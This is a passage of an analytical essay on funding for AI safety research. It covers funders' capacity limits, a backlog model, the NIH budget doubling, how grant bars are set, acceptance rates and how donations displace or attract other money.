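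The effect was strongest in occupations tied to defence. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* reports Goolsbee's finding that pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers but not for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. If so, a dollar buys only 67 to 77% of the research those estimates imply. Firms without government money also had to pay their scientists more, so public funding crowded out some private research.

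The AI safety field is small compared with the machine learning labour market, so higher pay should attract more people than it did in American physics. The shortage is likely to be worse among people who already know the field well. If two safety groups compete for the same research lead, the main result is a higher salary for that person, and one group still has a vacancy.

Funders can also pay established scientists to change topic, and the economist Kyle Myers has measured what that costs. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), he studied competitions in which the NIH set aside money for a narrow subject. Each competition offered roughly $2–3 million, for subjects such as childhood brain tumours (Myers 2019, *Scientist led or mission oriented*). Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated NIH budget limits. The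 winners published more than the losers, and their work was closer to the subject the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

To estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change their research, Myers looked at which scientists entered each competition, how much money it offered and how far its subject was from their earlier work. A scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30%. Similarity to past work mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

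At that price, the $10 million for Tsimerman's institute, which encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety, would pay for two or three scientists to change their research by 30%. The cost is probably lower for mathematicians, because they have no laboratories to convert. Machine-learning researchers already work closer to AI safety, and students haven't specialised yet. Even expensive moves can be worthwhile. Myers found that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost.

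New organisations add capacity when existing ones can't grow fast enough. In 2026 Coefficient opened a call for founders of AI safety organisations, described in *Project Tailwind*. Coefficient also pays a bounty for successful founder referrals and has started a talent scout programme.

Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three sizes of grant. Pre-seed funding of $200,000 to $2 million covers 9 to 18 months of developing an idea and building a team. Seed funding of $2 million to $20 million covers 18 to 36 months of launching and growing an organisation. Scale funding of $20 million to over $200 million is for exceptional founding teams or organisations with a strong record. A founder whose idea is going well can apply for the next size after three months. Budgets can include salaries high enough to compete for top talent.

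How much capacity this adds depends on where the founders come from. If a research lead leaves one safety group to start another, the field gains an organisation but an existing team loses its lead. Coefficient particularly wants people who now work at AI companies. They would bring new experience to the nonprofits, though some may already be doing useful safety work in their current jobs. Coefficient also advises would-be founders to consider starting a team inside an existing organisation. Grantmaker time remains a limit, and Coefficient doesn't expect to answer every submission.

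AI progress could loosen several of these limits at once if AI systems did more of the research, because funders could then get results by paying for compute, with less hiring. The size of the gain depends on how much work people still have to do. Suppose a safety project takes a researcher ten weeks, six of them spent writing code and running experiments. If AI did those six weeks of work instantly, the researcher could finish 2.5 projects in the time one takes now. More compute would not raise this further, because the researcher would still need four weeks per project to choose the question and check the answer.

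Large compute budgets don't show that compute can replace researchers. A better test would be to give research groups more compute without new staff and compare what they produce. Coefficient Giving still finds too few people for the promising projects it identifies, which suggests that compute has not yet replaced many researchers.

### A model of the backlog

If far more money arrives than the field can use, some of it has to wait. Pierre Chuzeville tried to estimate how much. He published his model, *AI safety philanthropic capital*, in July 2026, before Anthropic listed its shares. It is one person's work, and he calls it a scenario model rather than a forecast.

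The model starts with the wealth of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, then estimates how much of it they can sell, how much they pay out each year and what share goes to AI safety in a strict sense. In the base case, this gives a funding target of $6.84 billion for 2028, 31 times the 2025 figure of $0.22 billion. By a separate estimate of capacity, the field could responsibly use only $0.92 billion in 2028, or 4.2 times the 2025 figure. Capacity catches up with the target in 2033, after about $20 billion has had to wait or go elsewhere.

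The 31-fold rise depends on assumptions about a few donors. The model's yearly amounts imply that Anthropic's founders give 4.7% of their pool to AI safety each year and the OpenAI Foundation gives 1.4% of its pool. Most of the money arrives at once because the model assumes both can start selling shares in 2028. Chuzeville notes that if the founders owned one more percentage point of Anthropic, they would add $326 million a year. The share listing has already made one input out of date, since the founders' pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the offering price, compared with $78.3 billion for their pool in the model.

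The 4.2-fold rise follows from the model's assumption about capacity. Capacity growth of about 60% a year roughly reproduces Chuzeville's backlog and catch-up date, so it can stand in for his assumption. The table shows how the results change with other growth rates if the yearly target stays at $6.84 billion.

| Money the field can use in 2028 | Yearly growth in capacity | Capacity reaches the target | Total backlog by then |
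|---|---|---|---|
| $0.92bn (Chuzeville) | 60% | 2033 | $20bn |
| $0.92bn | 30% | 2036 | $33bn |
| $0.92bn | 100% | 2031 | $14bn |
| $1.85bn (Manifund's 2026 total) | 60% | 2031 | $11bn |

The last row matters because funders already expect to commit twice as much in 2026 as the field could use in 2028 under the model. Either the modeled capacity is too low, or the field is already receiving more than it can use well. The comparison isn't exact, because Manifund counts a broader set of work and part of the 2026 money will pay for later years. The projected growth also depends on the starting point. The 2028 target would be a 12-fold rise from Manifund's 2025 total, which is more than twice Chuzeville's.

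A large backlog is plausible if most of the pledged money arrives within a year or two. Its size is a guess, and there is little data on how fast capacity grows, which is the assumption that matters most.

### What happened when the NIH budget doubled

American medical research went through a similar surge in funding. Between 1998 and 2003, the yearly NIH budget rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion, an increase of 76% after general inflation. Growth then dropped to 3% in 2004 and to zero by 2007, so the budget fell in real terms. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) examines how this affected researchers. The table adds up the paper's figures for first-time and previously funded applicants for the NIH's standard research grants.

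| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Awards | 6,266 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Success rate | 31% | 30% | 21% |

The number of awards rose by only 19% while the NIH's budget nearly doubled, so most of the new money must have gone into larger grants or other programmes. Applications kept rising after the budget stopped growing, partly because the extra money had brought in more researchers who needed grants. By 2006 the NIH was making fewer of these awards than before the doubling, even though its budget was much larger.

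Young scientists suffered much of the harm. Laboratories used the money to hire postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after their doctorates), while the number of scientists leading their own projects barely changed. About three quarters of postdocs in the 1970s went on to academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20–30% of the larger group in the 2000s to find positions in academic research.

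It is hard to tell how much extra science the doubling of the NIH budget bought. Biomedical publications from US laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999, and biology and medicine did not increase their share of American scientific articles. Freeman and Van Reenen caution that nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling, and that counting articles misses changes in quality. They still think the NIH would have got more from the same money by spreading the increase over a longer time.

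Their argument uses a simple model of the workforce:

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) × K(t−1)

A field of 1,000 researchers in which 10% leave every year needs 100 newcomers a year to stay the same size. To double within a year, it needs 1,100 newcomers, but after that it needs only 200 a year, so most of the places for newcomers disappear as soon as the field reaches its new size. If it instead grows by 200 a year and doubles in five years, it needs between 300 and 380 newcomers a year, and the later drop to 200 is much smaller.

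Fast growth also causes more total disruption if disruption rises faster than the number of people hired. If a year's disruption grows with the square of the number hired that year, adding 100 people in one year causes five times as much disruption as adding 20 a year for five years.

The comparison is limited because the NIH was already a huge funder of an established science, and Congress set its budget each year, while foundations can hold money back until good projects appear. Freeman and Van Reenen also ask how to reach a permanently higher level of research at the lowest cost. A donor who expects transformative AI within three years needs results sooner, since research that arrives in year five may be too late to matter. The more weight donors put on the next few years, the more waste they should accept to grow the field quickly.

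### When growth does harm

Growing too quickly can do harm beyond wasting money. A weak project also employs people, some of whom would otherwise have joined a better one. It takes up managers' and grantmakers' time, and it is harder to close once it has staff than it would have been to turn down.

Weak projects also make up a larger share of grants when applications grow faster than the time grantmakers have to review them. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, of which 20 are good. Careful reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the weak ones, so 18 of the 26 grants, or 69%, go to good projects. Now suppose the funder receives 300 proposals, of which 30 are good, and rushed reviewers still approve 90% of the good ones but approve 25% of the weak ones. The funder then supports 27 good projects and about 68 weak ones. It funds 50% more good projects than before, but they make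 up only 28% of its grants.

Coefficient Giving's faster process deliberately trades some scrutiny for speed, especially for grants clearly above its bar. It says it puts impact ahead of moving money and will keep rejecting some good proposals. AI makes this trade harder because it makes applications easy to write. Coefficient automatically filters out Project Tailwind submissions that its systems identify as AI-generated.

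Growth also leaves organisations dependent on money that may stop. Tham (2020) studied NIH-funded laboratories whose grants were delayed at renewal. Over the two years around the delay, the laboratories cut spending by more than 20% in an average month and by over 90% at the lowest point. Most of the cuts were to payments to employees. Laboratories that had other grants made smaller cuts.

FAR.AI names five principal supporters, which should help if one withdraws. Coefficient's large grants to Redwood and Kairos run for two years, and its large grant to Epoch runs for three, so all three groups will need new money in 2028 or 2029. If AI shares have fallen by then, all three groups may have to cut staff at the same time.

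## How funders set the bar for approving a grant

To set a bar, funders estimate how much money they will have and what proposals they will see, choose a yearly budget, and work out the value of the weakest grant that budget would fund. Staff then compare each new proposal with that value.

### From a budget to a bar

The yearly budget depends mainly on how long the money should last. A foundation with $1 billion that earns 5% a year after inflation can spend about $80 million a year for 20 years, or $55 million a year for 50 years. If it spends slightly less than $50 million a year, the money never runs out. These rates come from Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, an early 2023 post by the organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

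The bar depends on both the budget and the proposals. In the ten-project example, the last grant a $5 million budget covered was worth 8 units of good per dollar. With $8 million, the funder also pays for the projects at 6, 5 and 4, so the bar falls to 4. If the budget stays at $5 million but three new proposals arrive, worth 18, 14 and 11, the best five projects are worth 20, 18, 15, 14 and 12, so the bar rises to 12. The funder then turns down the projects at 10 and 8, although nothing about them has changed. If the extra money and the new proposals arrive together, the bar stays at 8.

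In principle, a funder should compare each grant with the worst grant it will ever make, including grants many years away. Open Philanthropy described this ideal in a post but did not follow it. The author had tried to estimate value per dollar directly, and had seen others try, but never got recommendations he trusted more than his informal judgement. So he and his colleagues started from a spending rate that looked sustainable. Their spending could roughly double before it would use up the capital in about 20 years, so good proposals could grow faster than the capital for a while.

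The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects until it closed in August 2026, planned over a much shorter period. It spread donations over months but generally not years, so a windfall lowered its bar almost at once. A $5 million gift would have doubled its target budget for half a year. A foundation that spread the same gift over 20 years would have had only about $400,000 more to spend each year. The fund's managers said they did not save because they did not consider themselves experts on when to spend, they could not invest as boldly as their donors could, and donors had objected to funds that held on to money.

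The bar also determines the size of each grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how evaluators enter a curve for every applicant, showing how much good each additional dollar would do. The donor enters similar curves for how much to rely on each evaluator, and software simulates how the evaluators would divide the money.

A simplified case with one evaluator and two groups shows the effect. The first dollar to group A does 10 units of good, and the value of an additional dollar falls by one unit for every $100,000 the group receives. Group B starts at 6 units and loses one for every $200,000. An evaluator dividing $1 million to do the most good gives A $600,000 and B $400,000, and the last dollar to each does 4 units of good. With $1.6 million, the evaluator gives each group $800,000, and the last dollar to each does 2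 units. Both groups get larger grants even though neither has become better at its work.

### The bar after FTX

The FTX Future Fund, a new philanthropy that depended on its founders' wealth, collapsed in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed. The fund had been a major source of *longtermist* grants, which aim to improve the long-run future and go mostly to work on AI safety, pandemics and the effective altruism community.

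Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments the same month, apart from urgent grants that were very likely to pass any new bar. Meta shares, the source of much of its money, had also fallen, and the number of people seeking grants was growing. A funder's bar rises when it has less money or more good proposals to choose from.

To find the new bar, staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some from the FTX funders. They sometimes split a grant into parts, because the first $1 million to a project could be worth much more than the next. They sorted the list into tiers and compared what it would cost to fund everything down to each tier. They decided to fund the top four tiers. Grants in the fifth would pass only under certain conditions, for example if they didn't take too much staff time to investigate.

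About 40% of past longtermist money had gone to grants in the top four tiers, and about 70% to grants in the top five. Open Philanthropy considered 55% a reasonable estimate of the share that would have met the new bar, but stressed that falling short did not make the other grants bad. It also expected its longtermist giving to stay flat or rise, because so many good proposals now had no other funder. An outsider looking only at its yearly totals could therefore have missed the change in the bar.

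The rise in value per dollar depends on how quickly returns diminish, as well as on the share that failed. In the power-law model used earlier, a funder that cuts its spending on a fixed list to 55% of the earlier level multiplies its bar by 0.55^(−η), which is 1.8 for logarithmic returns (η = 1) and 1.35 for η = 0.5. Either increase would be a large change for people whose grants were due for renewal.

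### The 2023 list of marginal grants

The Long-Term Future Fund was short of money too. In August 2023, its reserves and firm promises for the next six months totaled about $1 million, against a target of $5 million. Its managers score applications from −5 to +5 and approve those whose average score is above a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and by August 2023 it was 2.9.

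To show donors what more money would buy, Long-Term Future Fund managers ranked six months of applications by score and added up the costs, starting with the highest-scoring application. They then wrote fictional grants based on real applications at each budget level. The table gives some of their examples.

| Budget for six months | Threshold at that budget | Grants that this budget adds |
|---|---|---|
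| $100,000 | not given | $55,000 for a computer scientist with a strong recommendation to study failures of advanced models for a year |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | $120,000 for a year of research on how language models work internally; $7,500 to help a physics PhD student move into AI safety |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for nine months of work with a senior researcher on safety evaluations; $15,000 to translate a blog series into Spanish |
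| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a researcher whose earlier grant had produced little to try a different subject |
| $10 million | below 2.0 | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers did not think would matter much |

One of the managers also described a typical close case. A recent graduate of a leading university asks for 6 to 12 months' pay to work on a project that excites their mentor but not the fund. The applicant is clearly able but has done nothing exceptional yet. The manager thought the median application of this kind would have narrowly passed before November 2022 but narrowly failed at the 2.5 threshold.

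The list also gives some evidence that the fund's pool of good proposals grew. Before November 2022, the fund normally used a threshold of 2.0, but it had never spent $7.5 million in six months at that threshold because too few applications met it. By 2023, enough applications met it to spend that much. Some of the growth may have come from people who would otherwise have applied to FTX's funders, in which case the field's total pool grew less than the fund's did.

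The scores cannot be used to estimate η, because they reflect how likely an application is to deserve funding, and the managers score carefully only near the threshold. If the scores had estimated good per dollar, the threshold at each budget would have measured the slope of the returns curve at that point.

The examples also leave out most of what the managers knew about the applicants, and that knowledge strongly affected their decisions. From the descriptions alone, few readers could tell that the physics student ranks above the project on safety evaluations. That makes it hard to judge a funder's bar from its public list of grants.

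### The largest grants of 2026

Coefficient Giving granted $160 million to Resolution, which the researcher Geoffrey Irving leads. That is more than 17 times the total the Long-Term Future Fund gave to 263 applicants in the year to March 2023. The Resolution grant and two others, over $70 million to Redwood Research and $68 million to Epoch AI, make up about 30% of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

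A grant can grow because the work has become more valuable. Coefficient's new three-year grant to Epoch is more than twice what it gave Epoch over the previous four years, so its yearly support rose by a factor of more than two and a half. Epoch's expansion suggests that Coefficient is paying for more work, not just more expensive work. Rapid AI progress may also have made work like Epoch's more useful to the people who rely on it.

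But a funder with more money and few good new projects would also make larger grants to groups it knows, as the example of A and B showed. The 2026 results of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) fit either explanation. Before the round, SFF estimated that it would grant $10–20 million in its largest track and up to $28 million across all three. According to Manifund, the final recommendations came to $63.1 million. The number of grants rose from 88 in 2025 to 115, and the average grant rose from about $390,000 to $549,000. Tallinn contributed about $34 million, almost the same as the year before, so Moskovitz's money accounts for the whole increase. Adding a second donor could have produced these results even if the applicants had not improved.

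The shortage of grantmakers is a third reason for large grants. Suppose the bar is 4 units of good per dollar. A $200,000 grant worth 6 units per dollar takes 40 hours to investigate, and a $20 million grant worth 5 units per dollar takes 200 hours. The small grant does 400,000 units more than the same money would at the bar, or 10,000 per hour of work. The large one does 20 million units more, or 100,000 per hour. A funder with more money than staff should make the large grant first, even though the small one does more good per dollar. If the funder never investigates the small one, it has in effect set a higher bar for small grants.

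This helps explain why Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", so it can prioritise its most important bets. A refusal from Coefficient is therefore weaker evidence of poor quality than a refusal from a funder with plenty of staff, especially for a small project.

### What acceptance rates can tell

Several funders publish how many applicants they accept. Manifund reports figures for a $1 million round that grantmaking.ai, the public database of projects seeking funding, completed in July 2026. Manifund also reports figures for the Corrigibility Research Fund, which pays for research on AI systems that let people correct them. For comparison, *ACX Grants Results 2025* by Astral Codex Ten covers the general grant round run by Scott Alexander's blog, and the European AI Fund's *What we learnt from the Ecosystem Grants Programme open call* covers a round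 for civil society groups working on AI's effects on society.

| Round | Applications | Funded | Acceptance rate | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% | $34,600 |
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | 581 | 33 | 6% | $30,300 |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round | over 100 | 8 | under 8% | $16,500 |
| ACX Grants, 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6% | not given |
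| European AI Fund | 159 | 7 | 4% | €28,600 |

The Long-Term Future Fund's acceptance rate in 2022–23 was five times higher than grantmaking.ai's in 2026, even though the field had far less money in 2022–23 and the two funders' grants were about the same size. These rates are poor evidence that small projects found it harder to get money in 2026, though they may have. Another 500 hopeless applications to the Long-Term Future Fund would have lowered its rate from 30% to 19% without changing which projects it funded.

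The grantmaking.ai figures are more useful because they include reviewers' judgments. Reviewers endorsed 91 applications, screened out 143, and did neither for the other 347. With unlimited money and the same standards, the acceptance rate would therefore have been about 16%. Most of the rejected applications lacked an endorsement, but 58 endorsed applications also received no grant from the round. Funding those at the average grant size would have cost another $1.8 million, which is tiny compared with what the large funders expected to give that year. However, endorsing an application is a weaker test than deciding to fund it, and some of the 58 may have found money elsewhere.

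Money limited how many applicants the European AI Fund could support. It had €200,000 to give and judged that it could have funded at least three times as many applicants, which would have raised its approval rate to 13% or more. Astral Codex Ten said it turned down some good ideas because it had too little money, and others because reviewers could not study them closely enough to feel comfortable backing them or had a conflict of interest, so extra money would have let it approve only some of them.

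Acceptance rates also depend on who is counted. SFF makes quick early grants, called Speculation Grants, which guarantee recipients a place in the next main round. Over 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received one, so a rate based on evaluated applications would exclude most applicants who were turned down for a Speculation Grant. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research, and it decides against many projects without ever receiving a proposal.

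### Finding the bar now

Coefficient's bar for AI safety has probably fallen since 2025. Its giving grew very fast, and it halved its bar for global health in 2026. If Coefficient strictly followed Berger's rule of equal returns across its funds, and the funds were in balance before, the AI bar would have halved too. With logarithmic returns and three times the spending, a halved bar would mean the pool of good projects had grown by half. But comparisons between causes as different as malaria and AI are rough, so halving is only a guess at the size of the fall.

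Repeating the 2023 ranking would give better evidence. Coefficient could publish the share of its 2024 and 2025 grants that it would approve today, and the share of its rejected proposals that it would now fund. In comments on the 2023 post, some readers asked Open Philanthropy to release the full list of tiers. Others objected that people would treat the list as a ranking of organisations, although the tiers applied to particular grants. People from Rethink Priorities and Lightcone, two groups that might have been on the list, said they would be happy to have their tiers made public. Publishing only the two overall shares would avoid the objection, because they wouldn't identify any organisation.

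Descriptions of borderline grants would help small donors more. The Long-Term Future Fund described, in fictional form, some of the most promising applications it had turned down, including one for $25,000 for research on a chess-playing language model. The fund's *The grant decision boundary* later described a mix of narrow acceptances and narrow rejections, also in fictional form. They ranged from $6,000 for weekend work on making language models easier to understand to $175,000 for three years of a PhD on predicting AI behaviour. The list didn't show which had been accepted, as one reader complained, but this hardly matters to a donor, because extra money would have gone to projects of about this quality or slightly below it.

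For a grant as large as Resolution's, the bar applies to the last part of the money. The grant's size would be much easier to interpret if Coefficient published what Resolution would have dropped with $120 million instead of $160 million. The bar would look high if the last $40 million paid for a whole line of research, and much lower if it mostly paid for a larger reserve or a few more months before the next fundraising round.

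Outsiders can collect some evidence about the bar by following the 58 endorsed applicants whom the grantmaking.ai round did not fund. If most have found other money within a year, the bar for small grants is probably low enough for projects of that quality. If most have given up for lack of money, it is probably too high for them, however much the large funders are giving.

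## What one donor's grant does to other donors' money

A large funder's bar is the good done per dollar by the weakest grant it still approves. A donor who knows roughly where that bar is can estimate what a gift achieves once other donors have reacted to it. If a dollar spent at the bar does 1 unit of good, a project worth 3 units per dollar does three times as much good with the same money.

### Counting the reactions

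Suppose a project is worth v per dollar, and the large funder responds to a donor's gift by cutting its own grant to that project by a share d of the gift. It spends the money it saves at its bar. Each dollar of the gift is then worth

(1 − d)v + d

If a dollar does 3 units of good in the project (v = 3) and 1 unit elsewhere, and 40% of a gift displaces the funder's money (d = 0.4), then 60 cents of each dollar given add to the project's budget and do 1.8 units of good. The other 40 cents replace the funder's money, which does 0.4 units elsewhere. The total is 2.2 units, while a donor who ignored displacement would have expected 3. If the whole gift displaces the funder's money (d = 1), each dollar does 1 unit of good, however good the project is.

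A gift can also attract money. Suppose a $1 gift displaces nothing and persuades someone else to add $1. Together, the two dollars do 6 units of good. But the second dollar would otherwise have done 1 unit at the bar, so the gift adds 3 + (3 − 1) = 5 units. Counting all 6 would treat the second dollar as if it had no other use. The table shows how much that other use matters.

| What the attracted dollar would have done otherwise | Value of the donor's dollar |
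|---|---|
| Nothing the donor values (0) | 6 |
| A grant at the bar (1) | 5 |
| An equally good project (3) | 3 |
| A better project (5) | 1 |

Two donors can also count the same gain twice. If each gives a dollar only on condition that the other does, each can truthfully claim to have raised the total from 2 units (the value of both dollars at the bar) to 6. But both are claiming the same gain of 4 units, so the two claims shouldn't be added together.

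Growth in funding affects both parts of the displacement formula. Suppose the funder's bar falls by half while the project stays as good as before. In the old units, each displaced dollar is now worth 0.5, so with d = 0.4 the gift's value falls from 2.2 to 2.0. With more money, the funder may also be more willing to pay for the project. If d rises to 0.8 as a result, the gift is worth only 1.0. Most of the loss in this example comes from the funder's greater willingness to pay rather than from the lower bar.

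### Why a small donor might match a large funder

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that displacement should not discourage small donors. His example in *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact* (Todd, 2021) is the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which had just received $11 million from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. If a donor gives the center another $1,000, its budget may grow, and the money does about as much good as the last $1,000 of the large grant. Or Open Philanthropy may give the center $1,000 less next time and spend it on another marginal grant. Either way, the donation does about as much good as the last $1,000 Open Philanthropy spends, and the donor only has to look through Open Philanthropy's grants database.

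A funder keeps adding to a grant until the last dollar is worth 1, so a top-up has v = 1. The formula then gives (1 − d) × 1 + d = 1 for every value of d, which means the donor doesn't need to know how much displacement there is.

Todd credits Carl Shulman with another argument for the same conclusion, based on donor lotteries. Ten people put in $10,000 each, and one of them, drawn at random, decides where the whole $100,000 goes. Each person still directs $10,000 on average, but the winner has enough money to justify weeks of research. If larger donors do more good per dollar, small donors can get the same advantage by entering a lottery.

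A commenter on Todd's essay doubted both halves of the main argument. They said a research group may already have hired everyone worth hiring, so extra money would sit in its account and reduce its next grant. They added that the large funder may have nothing nearly as good to spend the freed money on. Todd replied that returns diminish gradually and that an organisation can almost always find a use for 1% more money.

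Large fixed costs alone don't refute Todd's argument. If a group's next hire costs $150,000, a $1,000 gift has roughly a 1-in-150 chance of being the one that makes the hire possible, so on average it pays for about 1/150 of a hire. The commenter's objection holds when the next hire would be much worse than the last one, or when there is nobody to hire. Both are more likely in a field that is short of experienced people.

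Parity also depends on where the freed money goes. Todd assumed that it would stay within Open Philanthropy's budget for the long-run future. Coefficient now tries to equalise returns across all its funds, so some of the money could go to global health. If half of it does, and a donor thinks health grants at the bar do a tenth as much good as AI grants at the bar, that donor would value each freed dollar at 55 cents of AI funding. A donor who disagrees with Coefficient about which AI work is useful would also value the freed money less.

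The freed money may also go unspent. In 2021 Todd estimated that the effective altruism community was giving away about 1% of its available capital each year, which he thought too little. The rate has risen since. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's giving at more than $600 million in fiscal 2025, or about 3% of the roughly $21 billion in his fortune and their foundation. If most of the $2 billion that Coefficient was on track to give in 2026 comes from them, the rate is now several times higher. The couple want to give away most of their money as fast as they can, though it keeps growing. Freed money is therefore less likely to go unspent than it was in 2021, but it may still have to wait until a grantmaker has time to spend it.

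A donor who investigates a project and pays for all of it can ease Coefficient's shortage of staff time, because Coefficient saves the hours its staff would have spent on the project as well as the money, but a $1,000 top-up saves no staff time.

Parity doesn't apply to a project the large funder would never support. A gift to such a project displaces none of the funder's money, so it is worth v, which may be far above or far below 1.

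### Evidence from other charities

In one economic theory, displacement is nearly complete. Peter Warr's *The private provision of a public good is independent of the distribution of income* (1983) considers people who care about their own spending and the total that a shared cause receives, but not about who pays. Moving income from one giver to another then leaves the cause's total unchanged.

Suppose two donors have $12,000 each, and each gives until the project has as much money as they have left for themselves. Each gives $4,000, so the project gets $8,000. If $2,000 moves from the first donor to the second before they give, the first gives $2,000, the second gives $6,000, and the project still gets $8,000. If a third person instead gives the project $3,000, the original two donors cut their gifts to $3,000 each, and the project gets $9,000. The third person's $3,000 adds only $1,000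 because the other two give $2,000 less in total, so d is two thirds.

*On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) shows that this neutrality holds as long as nobody loses more income than they were giving. If $6,000 moves from the first donor to the second in the example, the first stops giving, the second gives $9,000, and the total rises. The theory also assumes that donors know what others give and get no satisfaction from the act of giving. Most people who give to charity don't fit these assumptions, but a professional funder that reads a group's accounts before renewing its grant comes much closer.

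*Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) used data on more than 8,000 American charities to estimate how government grants affected private donations. Successful charities tend to attract both kinds of money, which can hide crowding out, so the study relied on factors that change government grants but should not affect donations directly. It found crowding out of about 75%, nearly all of it because charities that received grants did less fundraising. A $10,000 grant led a charity to spend $1,370 less on fundraising, which reduced its donations by $7,271. Including the fundraising savings, the grant left the charity about $4,100 better off.

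Those figures describe a big public grant displacing many private gifts, so they don't give a value of d for a small donor adding to a Coefficient grantee's funding. The result does suggest that donors should ask how a grantee will respond to a grant. A safety group that stops fundraising after a large grant may lose willing donors, but a gift of a few thousand dollars is unlikely to change a group's fundraising.

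A large funder can also attract donors by showing that it trusts a charity. Karlan and List (2020), in *How can Bill and Melinda Gates increase other people's donations to fund public goods?*, ran two mail experiments with a charity that works on poverty. In the first, the charity wrote to past donors and offered only some of them matching money from the Gates Foundation. The offer brought in more and larger gifts. In the second, people who had never given were all offered a match, but only some of the letters named the Gates Foundation as its source. The letters that named it raised more money, and the effect lasted after the matching period ended. Karlan and List think donors took the name as a sign of quality.

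The experiments measured gifts to one charity. They didn't show what donors would otherwise have done with the money, so they don't establish whether total giving rose or whether other charities received less. In AI safety, Coefficient's name probably works as a similar signal, whereas a gift from an unknown individual gives other donors little information.

### Groups that limit one funder's share

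According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, such as Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation). A dollar from another donor can therefore let a group accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. Having several funders matters most in policy, where a group's sources of money affect whom it can influence.

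If a group takes at most a share s of its budget from Coefficient, each outside dollar lets it accept another s/(1 − s) dollars from Coefficient. The table's figures are net of what this extra money would have achieved in another grant at the bar, and they assume that the outside gift displaces no other funding.

| Most the group takes from Coefficient | Unlocked per outside dollar | Value of the outside dollar if v = 1.5 | Value if v = 3 |
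|---|---|---|---|
| One third | $0.50 | 1.75 | 4 |
| Half | $1 | 2 | 5 |
| Two thirds | $2 | 2.5 | 7 |

These figures hold only if the group has reached its limit and Coefficient wants to give it more. In 2021 some donors hoped that a similar effect applied to all of Open Philanthropy's grantees. A commenter on Todd's essay cited an interview with Holden Karnofsky, one of the organisation's leaders. Karnofsky had said that Open Philanthropy was nervous about paying more than half of a group's budget but often did so anyway. Todd added that it often paid 66% and sometimes 100%, and guessed that each dollar from another donor usually led Open Philanthropy to give less than a dollar more.

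Unlocked money is worth most when v is high, but that is also when a funder has the strongest reason to drop its own limit. A limit set by the grantee is more reliable because Coefficient can't waive it. Outside donors can ask a group whether a limit applies, who set it, and whether the group has reached it.

These limits probably hold back less of Coefficient's money now than in 2025. Manifund estimates that giving by all other funders will rise from about $157 million in 2025 to about $850 million in 2026, much faster than Coefficient's own giving. If the other money reaches the same groups, more of them can accept everything Coefficient wants to give, and another dollar from other funders won't increase Coefficient's grants to those groups.

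Coefficient Giving also claimed in October 2025 that it could typically offer outside funders options 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. If so, a donor with good advice could ordinarily find projects with v = 3. But Coefficient attributed the range partly to unlocked money and partly to projects that Good Ventures declines, so multiplying it by a match would count the unlocked money twice. In the table, a project worth only 1.5 reaches 2 if its group takes at most half its budget from Coefficient. Coefficient was also recruiting donors when it made the estimate, which predates the growth of 2026.

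### Formal matching

Coefficient has occasionally offered grantees formal one-to-one matches to encourage them to find other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a more detailed scheme, described in *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*. An applicant proposes a matching rate, a fundraising target, a deadline and an amount it would like as an ordinary grant first. In SFF's example, an institute asks for $35,000 outright, plus $2 for every $1 it raises from other donors, on up to $50,000 of donations. If SFF's process recommends $100,000 in total, the institute gets the $35,000 and a pledge of up to $65,000 in matching funds, and needs $32,500 from other donors to claim the full pledge.

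SFF's software favours applicants who ask for a match. It calculates the value of each applicant's recommended grant from the evaluators' curves, then recalculates it with the outside donations included. It divides the second figure by the first to get a "leverage multiplier", which it applies to the applicant's curves before allocating the money.

None of the steps SFF lists subtracts what the outside donations would have done elsewhere. Suppose SFF pledges $100,000 to a group that produces 3 units of value per dollar, and the group raises another $100,000 from outside donors. The pledge alone produces 300,000 units and the two together produce 600,000, so the multiplier is 2. If the outside money would otherwise have gone to projects at the bar, which produce 1 unit per dollar, the pledge added 500,000 units and the multiplier should be 1.67. If half of the outside money would have reached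 the group anyway and the other half would have gone to projects at the bar, the multiplier should be 1.33.

Some matched donations might have been made anyway. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) counts donations promised before the matching pledge, provided the money arrives afterwards, and donors don't need to have heard of the match. These rules are easy to apply, but if they inflate the multiplier, the match could draw money towards groups with matches and away from groups without them. SFF has other reasons for the scheme, such as helping grantees become less dependent on its funders.

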